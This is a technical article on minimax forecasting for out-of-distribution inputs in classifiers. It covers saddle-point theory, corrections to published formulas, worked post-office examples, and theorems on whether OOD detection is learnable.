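Each loss has its own entropy. Under a proper score, the best action is to forecast $P$, so the entropy is the expected score of that forecast. For the log score, this is the Shannon entropy, and for the Brier score it is $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$. If the decision maker must name one label and loses 1 for a wrong answer, the entropy is one minus the probability of the most likely label. All three entropies are highest at the uniform distribution, where they equal 2.303, 0.9 and 0.9 for ten labels.

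The highest entropy in a set $\Gamma$ of possible distributions solves the game in which nature moves first and the decision maker sees its choice before acting. The minimax problem has the opposite order. Moving second can only help, so

$$\sup_{P \in \Gamma}\, \inf_a\, L(P,a)\ \le\ \inf_a\, \sup_{P \in \Gamma}\, L(P,a).$$

The two sides are equal if the game has a saddle point. This is a pair $(P^*, a^*)$ from which neither player can gain by changing their choice alone:

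$$L(P, a^*)\ \le\ L(P^*, a^*)\ \le\ L(P^*, a) \quad \text{for all } P \in \Gamma \text{ and all } a.$$

Grünwald and Dawid show that if a saddle point $(P^*, a^*)$ exists, $P^*$ has the highest generalized entropy in $\Gamma$, and $a^*$ has the lowest worst-case expected loss. Under a strictly proper score, the saddle point has the form $(P^*, P^*)$, so a forecaster can solve the minimax problem by reporting the distribution in $\Gamma$ that maximizes this entropy.

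For two labels under the log score, the saddle point is easy to find in a table of expected scores.

| Forecast for label 1 | True probability 0.1 | True probability 0.5 | True probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.325 | 1.204 | 2.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 | 2.083 | 1.204 | 0.325 |

The score is always 0.693 in the middle row, so nature gains nothing by changing the true probability. In the middle column, any forecast other than 0.5 does worse. A forecast with the same expected score under every distribution in $\Gamma$ is called an equalizer rule, and the uniform prediction is an equalizer rule whenever the score is symmetric.

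With finitely many outcomes and a bounded loss, the theorem holds if $\Gamma$ is convex and closed (it includes its boundary) and the set of loss profiles that the decision maker can achieve is also closed. The set of all distributions over $K$ labels is convex and closed, and the Brier score never exceeds 2, so the Brier score meets these conditions.

The log score is unbounded, so it needs a different theorem from Grünwald and Dawid, which requires the entropy to change smoothly along lines through the maximizing distribution. A straight line from any other distribution over the labels to the uniform distribution can be extended slightly past it, because the uniform distribution gives every label a positive probability. The entropy is smooth at the uniform distribution, so this theorem covers the log score at an OOD input.

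None of this shows that a forecaster should prepare for the worst case. Grünwald and Dawid say that they neither advocate nor criticize minimax reasoning.

### A sign error in the Bregman formula

Liu and colleagues apply the theorem to a family called separable Bregman scores, which includes the log and Brier scores. They build each score from a function $\psi$ of a single probability:

$$s(p, p^*) = \sum_{k=1}^K \Big\{ [p^*_k - p_k]\, \psi'(p^*_k) - \psi(p^*_k) \Big\}.$$

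Both versions of their paper say that $\psi$ is strictly concave, but the examples they give, $\psi(p) = p \log p$ for the log score and $\psi(p) = p^2 - 1/K$ for the Brier score, are convex. Grünwald and Dawid use the same examples and correctly require $\psi$ to be convex.

The difference matters because the generalized entropy of these scores is $-\sum_k \psi(p_k)$, which is highest at the uniform distribution if $\psi$ is strictly convex but would be lowest there if $\psi$ were strictly concave. With $\psi(p) = -p^2$ and ten labels, for example, the supposed entropy would be 0.1 for the uniform distribution and 1 for a distribution that is certain of one label. Liu and colleagues find the uniform distribution by setting derivatives to zero, which gives the same result in both cases and so doesn't show whether it is a maximum or a minimum.

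The printed formula also swaps the forecast and the truth, if $p$ is the forecast and $p^*$ the truth as in the rest of the paper. With $\psi(p) = p \log p$, it reduces to $-\sum_k p_k \ln p^*_k$, while the expected log score is $-\sum_k p^*_k \ln p_k$. Taken literally, the printed version would make the game pointless, because nature could make the loss infinite for any forecast by giving zero probability to a label with positive forecast probability.

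The result still holds despite both errors. If $\psi$ is strictly convex and the roles are assigned correctly, every score in the family is strictly proper. Each score is also symmetric, because the same $\psi$ applies to every label. The averaging proof for symmetric scores then applies.

### When the labels are not interchangeable

The uniform prediction is minimax because the log and Brier scores treat all labels alike. The minimax prediction is different if the score penalizes some mistakes more than others.

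Suppose a clerk must hold or release a parcel marked with an unfamiliar symbol, which may mean that the contents are hazardous. Releasing a hazardous parcel gives a loss of 9, holding a harmless one gives a loss of 1, and the right decision gives no loss. A clerk who holds the parcel with probability $a$ has an expected loss of $9(1-a)$ if it is hazardous and $a$ if it is harmless.

| Probability of holding the parcel | Expected cost if hazardous | Expected cost if harmless | Worst case |
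|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

As $a$ rises, the first cost falls and the second rises, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. Solving $9(1-a) = a$ gives $a = 0.9$, so the minimax choice is to hold the parcel with probability 0.9. An even split would make the worst-case cost five times as high. If the two errors cost $c_1$ and $c_2$, the minimax probability of holding is $c_1/(c_1+c_2)$, which is one half only if the costs are equal.

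The theorem of Grünwald and Dawid still applies, but the distribution with the highest generalized entropy is no longer uniform. If the parcel is hazardous with probability $q$, the expected loss is $9q$ for releasing it and $1-q$ for holding it. The generalized entropy is the smaller of the two, and it is highest at $q = 0.1$, where it equals 0.9. Nature does best by choosing this low probability, because a clerk who knew the risk was higher would hold the parcel and expect a smaller loss.

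The clerk cannot decide what to do from this distribution alone. At $q = 0.1$, holding, releasing and any random mixture of the two all have an average loss of 0.9, but only the mixture with $a = 0.9$ limits the worst-case loss to 0.9. Grünwald and Dawid give a similar example, in which someone guesses one of two outcomes and loses 1 for a wrong guess. The highest-entropy distribution is an even split, and every way of guessing is equally good against it, but only guessing at random with equal probabilities is minimax.

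Suppose a classifier gave "hazardous" and "harmless" a probability of one half each. If the clerk took those probabilities at face value, they would expect to lose 4.5 by releasing the parcel and 0.5 by holding it, so they would always hold it. Their worst-case cost would be 1, only slightly above the minimum of 0.9. If they mistakenly used the forecast of one half as the probability of holding the parcel, their worst-case cost would rise to 4.5.

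The choice of a baseline can also make the labels asymmetric. Suppose 90 per cent of parcels are harmless, and engineers measure a forecast by how much worse its log score is than that of a fixed forecast of 0.9 for harmless and 0.1 for harmful. Any other forecast gives one of the labels a lower probability than the baseline does, and so scores worse than the baseline if that label is true. The minimax forecast is therefore the baseline, which has a worst-case difference of zero. Grünwald and Dawid note more generally that the entropy for the log score, and the decision problem as a whole, depend on the reference measure used to define the score.

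The uniform prediction also depends on the list of labels. If the post office split the label 1 into two labels, one for each way of writing it, the uniform prediction over the eleven labels would give the digit 1 a probability of 2/11 instead of 1/10.

In the 2022 version, Liu and colleagues say that the uniform strategy assumes all the classes are semantically distinct. Their example is a cancer prognosis model, where nature would put the probability on a type of cancer that needs completely different treatment from the one the model predicted. The mathematics does not capture this idea, because the log and Brier scores count two wrong labels with the same forecast probability as equally wrong, even if one would lead to nearly the right treatment and the other to a dangerous one. To account for the difference, a hospital would have to include the consequences of treatment in the loss, and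 the minimax choice would then depend on them, as it does for the clerk.

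## Combining the learned prediction with the uniform one

The uniform prediction is the minimax choice for OOD inputs, but a classifier in use receives familiar inputs as well. Liu and colleagues give a solution for the whole input space, which combines the uniform prediction with what the classifier has learned:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, x \in \mathcal{X}_{\text{IND}})\; p^*(x \in \mathcal{X}_{\text{IND}}) + \frac{1}{K}\; p^*(x \notin \mathcal{X}_{\text{IND}}).$$

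The domain probability, $p^*(x \in \mathcal{X}_{\text{IND}})$, is the probability that the input belongs to the in-distribution region $\mathcal{X}_{\text{IND}}$. For example, suppose a digit classifier has learned to give one label 0.91 and each of the others 0.01, and the domain probability is 0.8. The combined prediction then gives the favoured label $0.8 \times 0.91 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.748$ and each other label 0.028.

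Their proposition takes as given the prediction that the model has learned for in-distribution inputs and the true domain probability. It does not explain how to find the domain probability, which may be harder than the original classification problem. Liu and colleagues write that their aim is to show that a good solution has to take the domain probability into account, "not to construct a practical algorithm". They argue that if the domain probability were unnecessary, it would not appear in the unique optimal forecast.

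### When the classifier knows which inputs are familiar

Suppose every input lies either inside the region or outside it, and the classifier can distinguish the two cases. The domain probability is then always 1 or 0, so the formula switches between the learned prediction inside the region and a probability of $1/K$ for every label outside it. Liu and colleagues describe the formula in much the same way.

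The proof holds in this case. The worst-case risk is again a weighted sum of an in-distribution term and an OOD term, and because no input belongs to both regions, the forecaster can minimize the two separately:

$$\inf_p \sup_{p^*} S = (1-\varepsilon)\, \inf_p \sup_{p^*} S_{\text{IND}} + \varepsilon\, \inf_p \sup_{p^*} S_{\text{OOD}}.$$

The first term is fixed, because the proposition takes the learned prediction as given. The uniform prediction minimizes the second.

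The solution is therefore optimal only among forecasts that keep the learned prediction on familiar inputs. If that prediction is poor, a better model would lower the risk further. In the post office example, with 5 per cent of inputs OOD, the switch guarantees the total risk of 0.258 from the previous section, whatever the unfamiliar mark means. Improving the log score on familiar digits from 0.15 to 0.10 would lower the guaranteed risk to 0.210.

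The guaranteed risk depends on how common OOD inputs are, but the best forecast does not, because the forecaster chooses it separately for each input. The table compares the switch with the overconfident classifier, which assigns each wrong label a probability of 1/9000 on unfamiliar marks.

| Share of OOD inputs | Guaranteed risk of the switch | Worst-case risk of the overconfident classifier |
|---|---|---|
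| 1% | 0.172 | 0.240 |
| 5% | 0.258 | 0.598 |
| 20% | 0.581 | 1.941 |
| 50% | 1.226 | 4.627 |

Each extra percentage point of OOD inputs raises the switch's guaranteed risk by about 0.022. A post office that expected 1 per cent of its inputs to be OOD and received 20 per cent would still be using the right forecasts, but its risk would be more than three times what it had planned for.

### Two meanings of the domain probability

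Liu and colleagues use the same symbol, $p^*(x \in \mathcal{X}_{\text{IND}})$, for two quantities. In the proof, it is the share of all inputs that are in-distribution, which is 0.95 for the post office. In the formula, it is a weight that has to be the probability of membership given the particular input $x$, because the formula comes from the product rule of probability, but the printed version leaves out "given $x$".

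Using the overall share as the weight would give a bad forecast. On the unfamiliar mark, the label 7 would receive $0.95 \times 0.999 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.954$, and each other label about 0.005. If the true label were 1, the log score would be 5.28. The unfamiliar marks alone would then add $0.05 \times 5.28 = 0.264$ to the total risk, more than the switch's guarantee for all inputs together.

### When membership is uncertain

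The proof does not cover weights between 0 and 1, although the formula looks as if it should also work for them. The proof requires the two regions to be disjoint, and Liu and colleagues say explicitly in the 2022 version that the regions do not overlap.

Suppose the post office now has to tell only 1 from 7, and some writers add a short upstroke to a vertical line. Digits with this mark make up 1 per cent of the digits on domestic mail and 19 per cent of those on foreign mail. If 95 per cent of digits are domestic, a digit with the mark is equally likely to be domestic or foreign, because $0.95 \times 0.01 = 0.05 \times 0.19$. In the training data, domestic writers mean 1 by it nine times out of ten, but we know nothing about what foreign writers mean by it.

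Here the domain probability is the chance that the mark came from the source of the training data. Write $w$ for this probability, $f$ for the learned prediction and $r$ for the unknown label probabilities of the other source. If the learned prediction is correct for domestic mail, the true probabilities for the mark are

$$q = w f + (1-w)\, r.$$

With $w = 0.5$ and $f = (0.9, 0.1)$, the probability that the mark means 1 is $0.45 + 0.5\, r_1$. Since $r_1$ can be anything from 0 to 1, the true probability lies between 0.45 and 0.95. The mixture formula gives $0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70$.

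One way to justify this answer is to assume that $r$ is uniform. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019), which uses density models to implement a similar formula, divides the label probabilities the same way. It makes the second part uniform on the grounds that unfamiliar inputs typically have no relation to the task. If the unknown labels are evenly spread, the mixture is the true distribution, and no other forecast has a lower expected loss under a strictly proper score. But this assumes something about what foreign writers mean, while the minimax argument is supposed to work whatever they mean.

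Liu and colleagues do not work through the case in which an input may or may not belong to the training distribution. The comparisons below are direct calculations, not published findings about their formula.

### Minimizing the worst-case loss

The set of possible true distributions is well known in robust statistics as an $\varepsilon$-contamination model, in which a fixed share of a known distribution is replaced by an arbitrary one. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, show that the worst-case expected loss over such a set is a weighted average of the mean loss under the known distribution and the largest possible loss. In the present notation, it is

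$$w \sum_{k} f_k\, s(p,k) + (1-w)\, \max_k s(p,k).$$

Nature cannot change the first part, so it maximizes the expected loss by putting the whole remainder on the label with the worst score. In the problems Chen and colleagues study, the largest loss can be infinite, so they restrict the contamination to a bounded region that holds most of the data. With finitely many labels, the largest log score is finite as long as the forecast gives every label positive probability.

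The proof fails because the learned prediction minimizes the first part of the expression and the uniform prediction minimizes the second, but the classifier can make only one forecast for the mark. Adding the two minima would give a log loss of $0.5 \times 0.325 + 0.5 \times 0.693 = 0.509$, which no single forecast can guarantee.

The mixture does not give the lowest guarantee either. If the true probability of the label 1 is $q_1$, the expected log loss of forecasting 0.70 is

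$$-q_1 \ln 0.7 - (1-q_1) \ln 0.3.$$

The expected log loss of a 0.70 forecast is highest when the true probability $q_1$ is at its lowest possible value, 0.45, where the loss is $0.45 \times 0.357 + 0.55 \times 1.204 = 0.823$. A forecast of 0.50 has a log loss of 0.693 for any $q_1$. Every other forecast has a higher worst-case expected loss, because $q_1$ could be 0.50, and in that case any forecast other than 0.50 has an expected loss above 0.693.

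The same argument works for the Brier score. The expected Brier loss with two labels is $2(p_1-q_1)^2 + 2q_1(1-q_1)$. For the mixture, it reaches 0.62 at $q_1 = 0.45$. A forecast of $p_1 = 0.50$ has an expected loss of 0.50 for every $q_1$, and any other forecast has a higher expected loss when $q_1 = 0.50$.

So the minimax forecast is 0.50 under both scores, even though half of these marks come from a source that the classifier predicts well. The learned prediction affects the forecast only when $w$ is above 0.556. Then $0.9w$ is greater than one half, so an even split is no longer possible, and the minimax forecast is the lowest possible probability, $0.9w$. Below 0.556, the exact value of $w$ makes no difference, which weakens the claim that a good solution always requires the domain probability.

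With more labels, the disagreement can be much smaller. Grünwald and Dawid mention neighbourhoods of this kind as a possible extension of their theory. They note that a forecaster could in principle find the minimax choice by maximizing entropy, although the solution may be hard to describe. For a finite list of labels, the solution is fairly simple. The forecaster starts with $w f_k$ for each label and adds the remaining probability to the smallest values first, keeping them level as they rise.

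In an example with ten labels and $w = 0.5$, the learned prediction is 0.91 for one label and 0.01 for each of the others. Multiplying by $w$ gives 0.455 for the favoured label and 0.005 for each of the others. Sharing the remaining 0.5 equally among the other nine labels raises each to 0.061, still below 0.455, so the favoured label gets none of it. Mixing the learned prediction with the uniform one gives 0.505 and 0.055 instead. The mixture's worst-case log loss is 1.892, against a minimum of 1.887, so the difference hardly matters here. The uniform prediction alone would have a loss of 2.303.

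### Minimizing the worst-case excess loss

Part of the loss at the short upstroke is unavoidable. A forecaster who knew the true probability would still have an expected log loss of 0.688 if it were 0.45, and 0.199 if it were 0.95. When the forecaster minimizes the worst-case loss, the worst case tends to be a probability near one half, partly because every forecast has a high expected loss there.

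Excess loss is a forecaster's loss minus the part that no forecaster could avoid. Grünwald and Dawid call the game with this loss the derived game, and consider it more natural than the original in many statistical problems. In *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) refer to excess loss as "regret" and trace the criterion of minimizing its worst case to a 1951 book review by the statistician Leonard Savage. They find this criterion particularly appealing because a forecast with a small worst-case regret is close to the best one in every possible situation. The argument for the original criterion is that it limits the forecaster's total loss, including the unavoidable part.

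Under the Brier score with two labels, the excess loss is $2(p_1-q_1)^2$. It is largest at whichever end of the range from 0.45 to 0.95 is further from the forecast, so the best forecast is the midpoint, 0.70, which the mixture formula also gives. The worst-case excess loss is $2 \times 0.25^2 = 0.125$ for this forecast, compared with 0.405 for a forecast of 0.50.

Under the log score, the excess is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

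$$D(q\,\|\,p) = -q_1 \ln p_1 - (1-q_1)\ln(1-p_1) - H(q_1),$$

where $H(q_1)$ is the entropy, or unavoidable loss. The divergence is a convex function of $q_1$, so its worst case is again at one end of the range. As the forecast rises from 0.45 to 0.95, the excess at the lower end grows and the excess at the upper end shrinks. The best forecast makes them equal:

$$-0.45 \ln p_1 - 0.55 \ln(1-p_1) - 0.688 = -0.95 \ln p_1 - 0.05 \ln(1-p_1) - 0.199.$$

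Collecting the logarithms on one side gives

$$\ln \frac{p_1}{1-p_1} = \frac{0.688-0.199}{0.5} \approx 0.979,$$

so $p_1$ is about 0.727. The worst-case excess is then 0.169, against 0.201 for the mixture. The best forecast is above the midpoint because the log score penalizes a given error more heavily when the truth is close to certainty.

A theorem that Grünwald and Dawid extend to other losses offers a check on this number. The lowest worst-case excess log loss equals the maximum average information that the label can give about which distribution is true. This information is greatest when the true distribution is 0.45 with probability 0.446 and 0.95 with probability 0.554. Their weighted average is 0.727, which has an entropy of 0.586, and the weighted average of their entropies is 0.417. The information is the difference, 0.169, as expected.

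The table gives the worst cases for four forecasts. The lowest value in each column shows which of them does best by that criterion.

| Forecast for the label 1 | Log loss | Brier loss | Excess log loss | Excess Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (uniform) | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0.405 |
| 0.70 (mixture) | 0.823 | 0.620 | 0.201 | 0.125 |
| 0.727 | 0.857 | 0.648 | 0.169 | 0.153 |
| 0.90 (learned) | 1.314 | 0.900 | 0.626 | 0.405 |

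The learned prediction is worst or tied for worst in every column. Which of the other three to choose depends on what the forecaster wants to limit.

The criteria agree again when membership is certain. The next table keeps the learned prediction at 0.9 and varies the domain probability.

| Domain probability | Possible true probabilities | Mixture, and lowest worst-case excess Brier loss | Lowest worst-case loss (both scores) | Lowest worst-case excess log loss |
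|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.225 to 0.975 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.635 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 to 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.727 |
| 0.75 | 0.675 to 0.925 | 0.80 | 0.675 | 0.811 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

When the domain probability is 0, nature's worst choices are definite labels. Someone who knew the label would have no loss, so the loss equals the excess loss. When the domain probability is 1, nature has no choice, and reporting the true label probabilities is best under any strictly proper score.

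### Why the Brier result holds for any number of labels

The mixture minimizes the worst-case excess Brier loss for every number of labels, every learned prediction and every domain probability. The excess Brier loss is the squared distance between the forecast and the true probabilities, so the minimax forecast is the point whose greatest distance from the possible true probabilities is smallest, which is the centre of the smallest ball that contains them all.

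The set of all distributions over $K$ labels is a simplex, which is a line segment for two labels, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. Its corners are the distributions $e_k$ that are certain of one label. Multiplying them by $1-w$ and adding $wf$ produces a smaller copy of the simplex with corners

$$c_k = w f + (1-w)\, e_k.$$

*Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) points out that a contaminated set consists of these corners and all mixtures of them. The point in such a set furthest from a given forecast is always a corner, so the forecaster needs to consider only the $K$ corners.

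The average of the corners is $m = wf + (1-w)u$, where $u$ is the uniform distribution. This is the mixture formula. Its squared distance from each corner is

$$\|m - c_k\|^2 = (1-w)^2\, \|u - e_k\|^2 = (1-w)^2\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right),$$

which is the same for all of them. For any other forecast $p$, the average squared distance is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^K \|p - c_k\|^2 = \|p-m\|^2 + (1-w)^2\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right).$$

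The largest distance is at least as great as the average, so every forecast other than $m$ has a higher worst case. With $w = 0.5$, the guarantee is $0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.125$ for two labels, as before, and 0.225 for ten. The learned prediction moves the small simplex but does not change its size, so it does not affect the guarantee.

The argument does not carry over to the log score, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a forecast and a corner of the simplex depends on where in the simplex they are.

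A version of the two-label result has appeared in work on missing data. Dominitz and Manski consider a population in which researchers can observe only some of the outcomes, and want to predict an outcome between 0 and 1 under squared loss. If they know the observed average and the observed share, but nothing about the missing outcomes, the forecast with the lowest worst-case excess is

$$(\text{observed average}) \times (\text{observed share}) + \tfrac{1}{2} \times (\text{missing share}).$$

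If the observed outcomes average 0.9 and half of all outcomes are missing, the midpoint is 0.70. Its worst-case excess is a quarter of the squared missing share, or 0.0625. That is half the figure for the Brier score, which counts the same error once for each label. If researchers must estimate the average from $n$ observed outcomes, the worst-case excess rises by the squared observed share divided by $4n$. With 100 observations, the increase is only 0.0006, so nearly all of the excess comes from the missing outcomes. Dominitz and Manski also show that the midpoint has a lower worst-case excess than the observed average, which researchers commonly use.

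### What counts as knowing the truth

Whether the mixture formula agrees with the excess Brier loss depends on what the forecaster's loss is measured against. So far, the baseline has been someone who knows how often the short upstroke means 1 across all mail, but not where any particular mark came from. A clerk who could read the postmark would do better, forecasting 0.9 for domestic mail and whatever the foreign writers mean for foreign mail.

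The worst case for foreign mail is again a definite label, which gives the clerk no loss. On domestic mail, the clerk's Brier loss is $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$, so their average loss is 0.09. Subtracting this constant from the worst-case loss of each forecast does not change which forecast is best, so the best forecast is again 0.50. The worst-case excess is $0.50 - 0.09 = 0.41$ for the uniform prediction and $0.62 - 0.09 = 0.53$ for the mixture.

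This second comparison is more suitable if each input is either inside or outside the region and the classifier cannot tell which. The true label probabilities are then either the learned ones or the unknown ones, not a blend. The mixture formula has the lowest worst-case excess Brier loss when both sources produce the same input and the true probabilities are a blend of the learned and unknown ones.

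## Whether the boundary of the training distribution can be learned

The minimax rule needs a detector that separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, and the detector's mistakes can add more risk than the rule removes. With a perfect detector, the rule guarantees the post office in the earlier example a total risk of 0.258. Suppose the detector wrongly rejects a quarter of the familiar digits, and that these are no harder to read than the rest. They now get the uniform prediction, which adds $0.95 \times 0.25 \times (2.303 - 0.15) = 0.511$ to the risk and brings the total to 0.769. The overconfident classifier, which has no detector, has a worst-case risk of 0.598. The rule's risk exceeds that once the detector rejects more than about 17 per cent of familiar digits.

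### Learning from one distribution only

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which extends their 2022 conference paper, studies when a learner can build such a detector. The learner receives only labelled in-distribution examples. It must then classify inputs from a mixture in which a share $\varepsilon$ comes from an OOD distribution it has never seen, giving in-distribution inputs their correct labels and labelling all others "OOD".

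In their terminology, a domain is a pair of distributions, one in-distribution and one OOD, mixed in some proportion. Detection is learnable over a set of domains if, as the training set grows, the learner's risk approaches the lowest risk that any detector in its class can achieve, and does so at a rate that holds for every domain in the set.

Let $R_{\text{in}}(h)$ be the average loss of a detector $h$ on in-distribution inputs and $R_{\text{out}}(h)$ its average loss on OOD inputs. Its risk on the mixture is again the weighted average of the two. Since the training data do not reveal $\varepsilon$, the learner needs a single detector that is close to the best one for every $\varepsilon$. Fang and colleagues show that this is possible only if

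$$\inf_h \big[(1-\varepsilon) R_{\text{in}}(h) + \varepsilon R_{\text{out}}(h)\big] = (1-\varepsilon) \inf_h R_{\text{in}}(h) + \varepsilon \inf_h R_{\text{out}}(h) \quad \text{for every } \varepsilon.$$

For the boundary to be learnable, some detector must come close to minimizing both kinds of error at once. The same obstacle arose with the mixture formula in the previous section.

The vertical line with a short upstroke violates the condition. It made up 1 per cent of domestic digits and 19 per cent of foreign ones. Suppose it is the only mark that the two kinds of mail share. Accepting it as familiar gives a risk of $0.19\varepsilon$, and rejecting it gives $0.01(1-\varepsilon)$. If 5 per cent of digits are foreign, both choices give a risk of 0.0095, whereas the right-hand side of the condition is zero, because accepting everything makes no errors on domestic mail and rejecting everything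 makes none on foreign mail. The post office should accept the mark if the foreign share is below 5 per cent and reject it if the share is above 5 per cent, but it cannot tell from domestic training data which case applies.

Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is not learnable over the set of all domains, because many of those domains have this kind of overlap. The only exception is a trivial class of detectors that all draw the same boundary.

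A second impossibility theorem shows that detection can be unlearnable even when the two distributions have disjoint supports. (The support of a distribution is the set of points around which every neighbourhood has positive probability.) The theorem applies if the class of detectors has a finite VC dimension, can reject any given input and has no limit on how many inputs a detector may accept. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can divide into accepted and rejected ones in every possible way. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension guarantees that a learner will succeed with enough data.

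Ordinary neural networks have a finite VC dimension. For fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that some architecture makes detection learnable over all domains with disjoint supports if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition. An MNIST image, for example, has 784 pixels with 256 grey levels each, which allows about $10^{1888}$ images. But with a single in-distribution label and finitely many inputs, detection is learnable only if the class of detectors contains almost every possible way of dividing those inputs, which is far more than any real network can represent.

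Researchers often evaluate detectors by the AUC, which is the probability that a random in-distribution input gets a higher score than a random OOD one. This measure does not depend on $\varepsilon$, but similar impossibility theorems hold for it.

Detection becomes learnable if the set of domains is small enough. One such case is a bounded input space with finitely many possible training distributions, provided that for each one a single detector can come close to the lowest achievable error on inputs from that distribution and on every OOD distribution that might accompany it. In another case, an equal mixture of the training and OOD distributions has a density between fixed positive limits over a known region, and some detector in a class of limited complexity makes no errors. Any part of the region without in-distribution inputs must then contain OOD inputs, and the upper limit prevents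 them from being concentrated in a tiny area. Fang and colleagues advise against expecting one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

### Disjoint supports are not enough

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) ignore the labels and ask only whether a learner can tell in-distribution inputs from the rest. Their definition of uniform learnability requires that a single sample size, set in advance by the target risk and the allowed probability of failure, be large enough for every domain. Non-uniform learnability is weaker because the learner must still stop after finitely many examples, but that number may depend on the distribution.

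They also describe a very cautious learner. It considers every domain that could have produced its training examples $S$, and accepts an input only if none of these domains has it in the OOD support:

$$\mathcal{B}(S) = \bigcap_{D:\ S \subseteq \text{supp}(D_{\text{in}})} \text{supp}(D_{\text{out}})^c.$$

This procedure never accepts an OOD input, but it may reject too many in-distribution ones. If the only assumption is that the two distributions have disjoint supports, it rejects everything except the training examples, because for any other input, some domain that fits the data puts the whole OOD distribution on that point.

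Learners that accept inputs more readily also fail. Suppose the in-distribution inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, and pick any point $y$ in it. In a rival domain, the in-distribution inputs avoid a tiny stretch around $y$, and every OOD input equals $y$. The two domains almost always produce the same training data, because examples rarely fall in such a small stretch. If the learner's expected risk is at most $\lambda$ in every domain, it therefore accepts $y$ with probability at most about $\lambda/\varepsilon$.

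The same limit holds for every $y$. When the in-distribution inputs really do fill the interval, the learner accepts at most a fraction $\lambda/\varepsilon$ of them on average and wrongly rejects the others, so

$$\lambda \ge (1-\varepsilon)\left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon}\right), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \lambda \ge \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon).$$

If 5 per cent of inputs are out-of-distribution, every learner has an expected risk of at least 0.0475 in some domain. A detector that accepts everything has a risk of 0.05, so training data can lower the worst-case risk by at most 0.0025.

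This result goes further than the second theorem of Fang and colleagues, because it allows any class of detectors and any number of examples. It also disproves a conjecture from their 2022 paper that detection is learnable if the class has a finite VC dimension and, for every domain, contains a detector that does well on both kinds of input. A class with a VC dimension of one is enough for the domains in the counterexample.

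### A gap of known size

The rival domain works because an OOD input can lie arbitrarily close to the training data. Garov and Chaudhuri therefore consider domains where the training and OOD supports are more than a known distance $\tau$ apart.

If inputs lie on a line with $\tau = 1$ and the training examples fall at 2, 2.5, 4 and 7.5, no OOD input can lie within 1 of any example. The learner can therefore safely accept everything from 1 to 5 and from 6.5 to 8.5. An input at 5.8 is more than 1 away from all four examples, so it might be OOD and the learner rejects it.

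If the in-distribution inputs are spread evenly from 2 to 8, the learner wrongly rejects those between 5 and 6.5, which are a quarter of the total. A fifth example at 5.8 would close this gap, because the learner would then treat everything from 4.8 to 6.8 as safe.

In more dimensions, the learner accepts any input within distance $\tau$ of an example. Any distribution has nearly all its probability in some bounded region, so with enough examples, very few familiar inputs are farther than $\tau$ from all of them. Detection is therefore non-uniformly learnable.

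However, no fixed sample size is enough for every domain. In one family of domains, $3N$ points are spaced $2\tau$ apart, and any $2N$ of them may be in-distribution while the other $N$ are OOD. A learner with $N$ examples has seen at most half of the in-distribution points and cannot tell the rest from the OOD points. Garov and Chaudhuri show that its expected risk in some domain is at least the smaller of $\varepsilon$ and $(1-\varepsilon)/2$. With 5 per cent of inputs OOD, this lower bound is 0.05, the same as the risk of accepting every input.

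A known limit $R$ on the diameter of the in-distribution support solves this. The proof divides the region where familiar inputs can lie into $M$ small cubes of diameter $\tau$, so that one example in a cube is enough to accept all of it. For a target risk $r$, cubes that each have a probability below $r/M$ can be ignored, because together they contain less than $r$. All $N$ examples miss a given heavier cube with a probability of at most $e^{-rN/M}$. The learner therefore succeeds with probability $1-\delta$ if

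$$N \ge \frac{M}{r} \ln \frac{M}{\delta}, \qquad M < \left(\frac{2\sqrt{n}\,R}{\tau}\right)^n,$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions. (The printed formula has $r$ in place of $\delta$ inside the logarithm, but the step before it gives this version.)

If $R$ is six times the gap and both $r$ and $\delta$ are 5 per cent, about 1,300 examples are enough on a line and about 50,000 in a plane. For images with 784 pixels, the bound on the number of cubes is roughly $10^{1980}$. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and real images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, so far fewer examples may be enough. But the theorem doesn't explain why detectors work on images.

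### Smooth densities and convex supports

A learner may not need a gap if it has other information about the distributions. Garov and Chaudhuri consider densities that satisfy $|f(x) - f(y)| \le C|x-y|^\gamma$ for known constants $C$ and $\gamma$. If the supports are disjoint and the OOD density satisfies this bound, the OOD density is zero at every in-distribution point and small nearby. On a line with $C = \gamma = 1$, for example, the probability that an OOD input falls within 0.1 of a given in-distribution point is at most 0.01. The learner can again accept a small neighbourhood of each example, with a small error on OOD inputs.

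If the in-distribution density is the smooth one, in-distribution inputs must be rare near the OOD support. The learner can then divide the space into cubes and accept those that contain enough training examples. In both versions, detection is non-uniformly learnable in general, and uniformly learnable if the in-distribution support has a known size limit.

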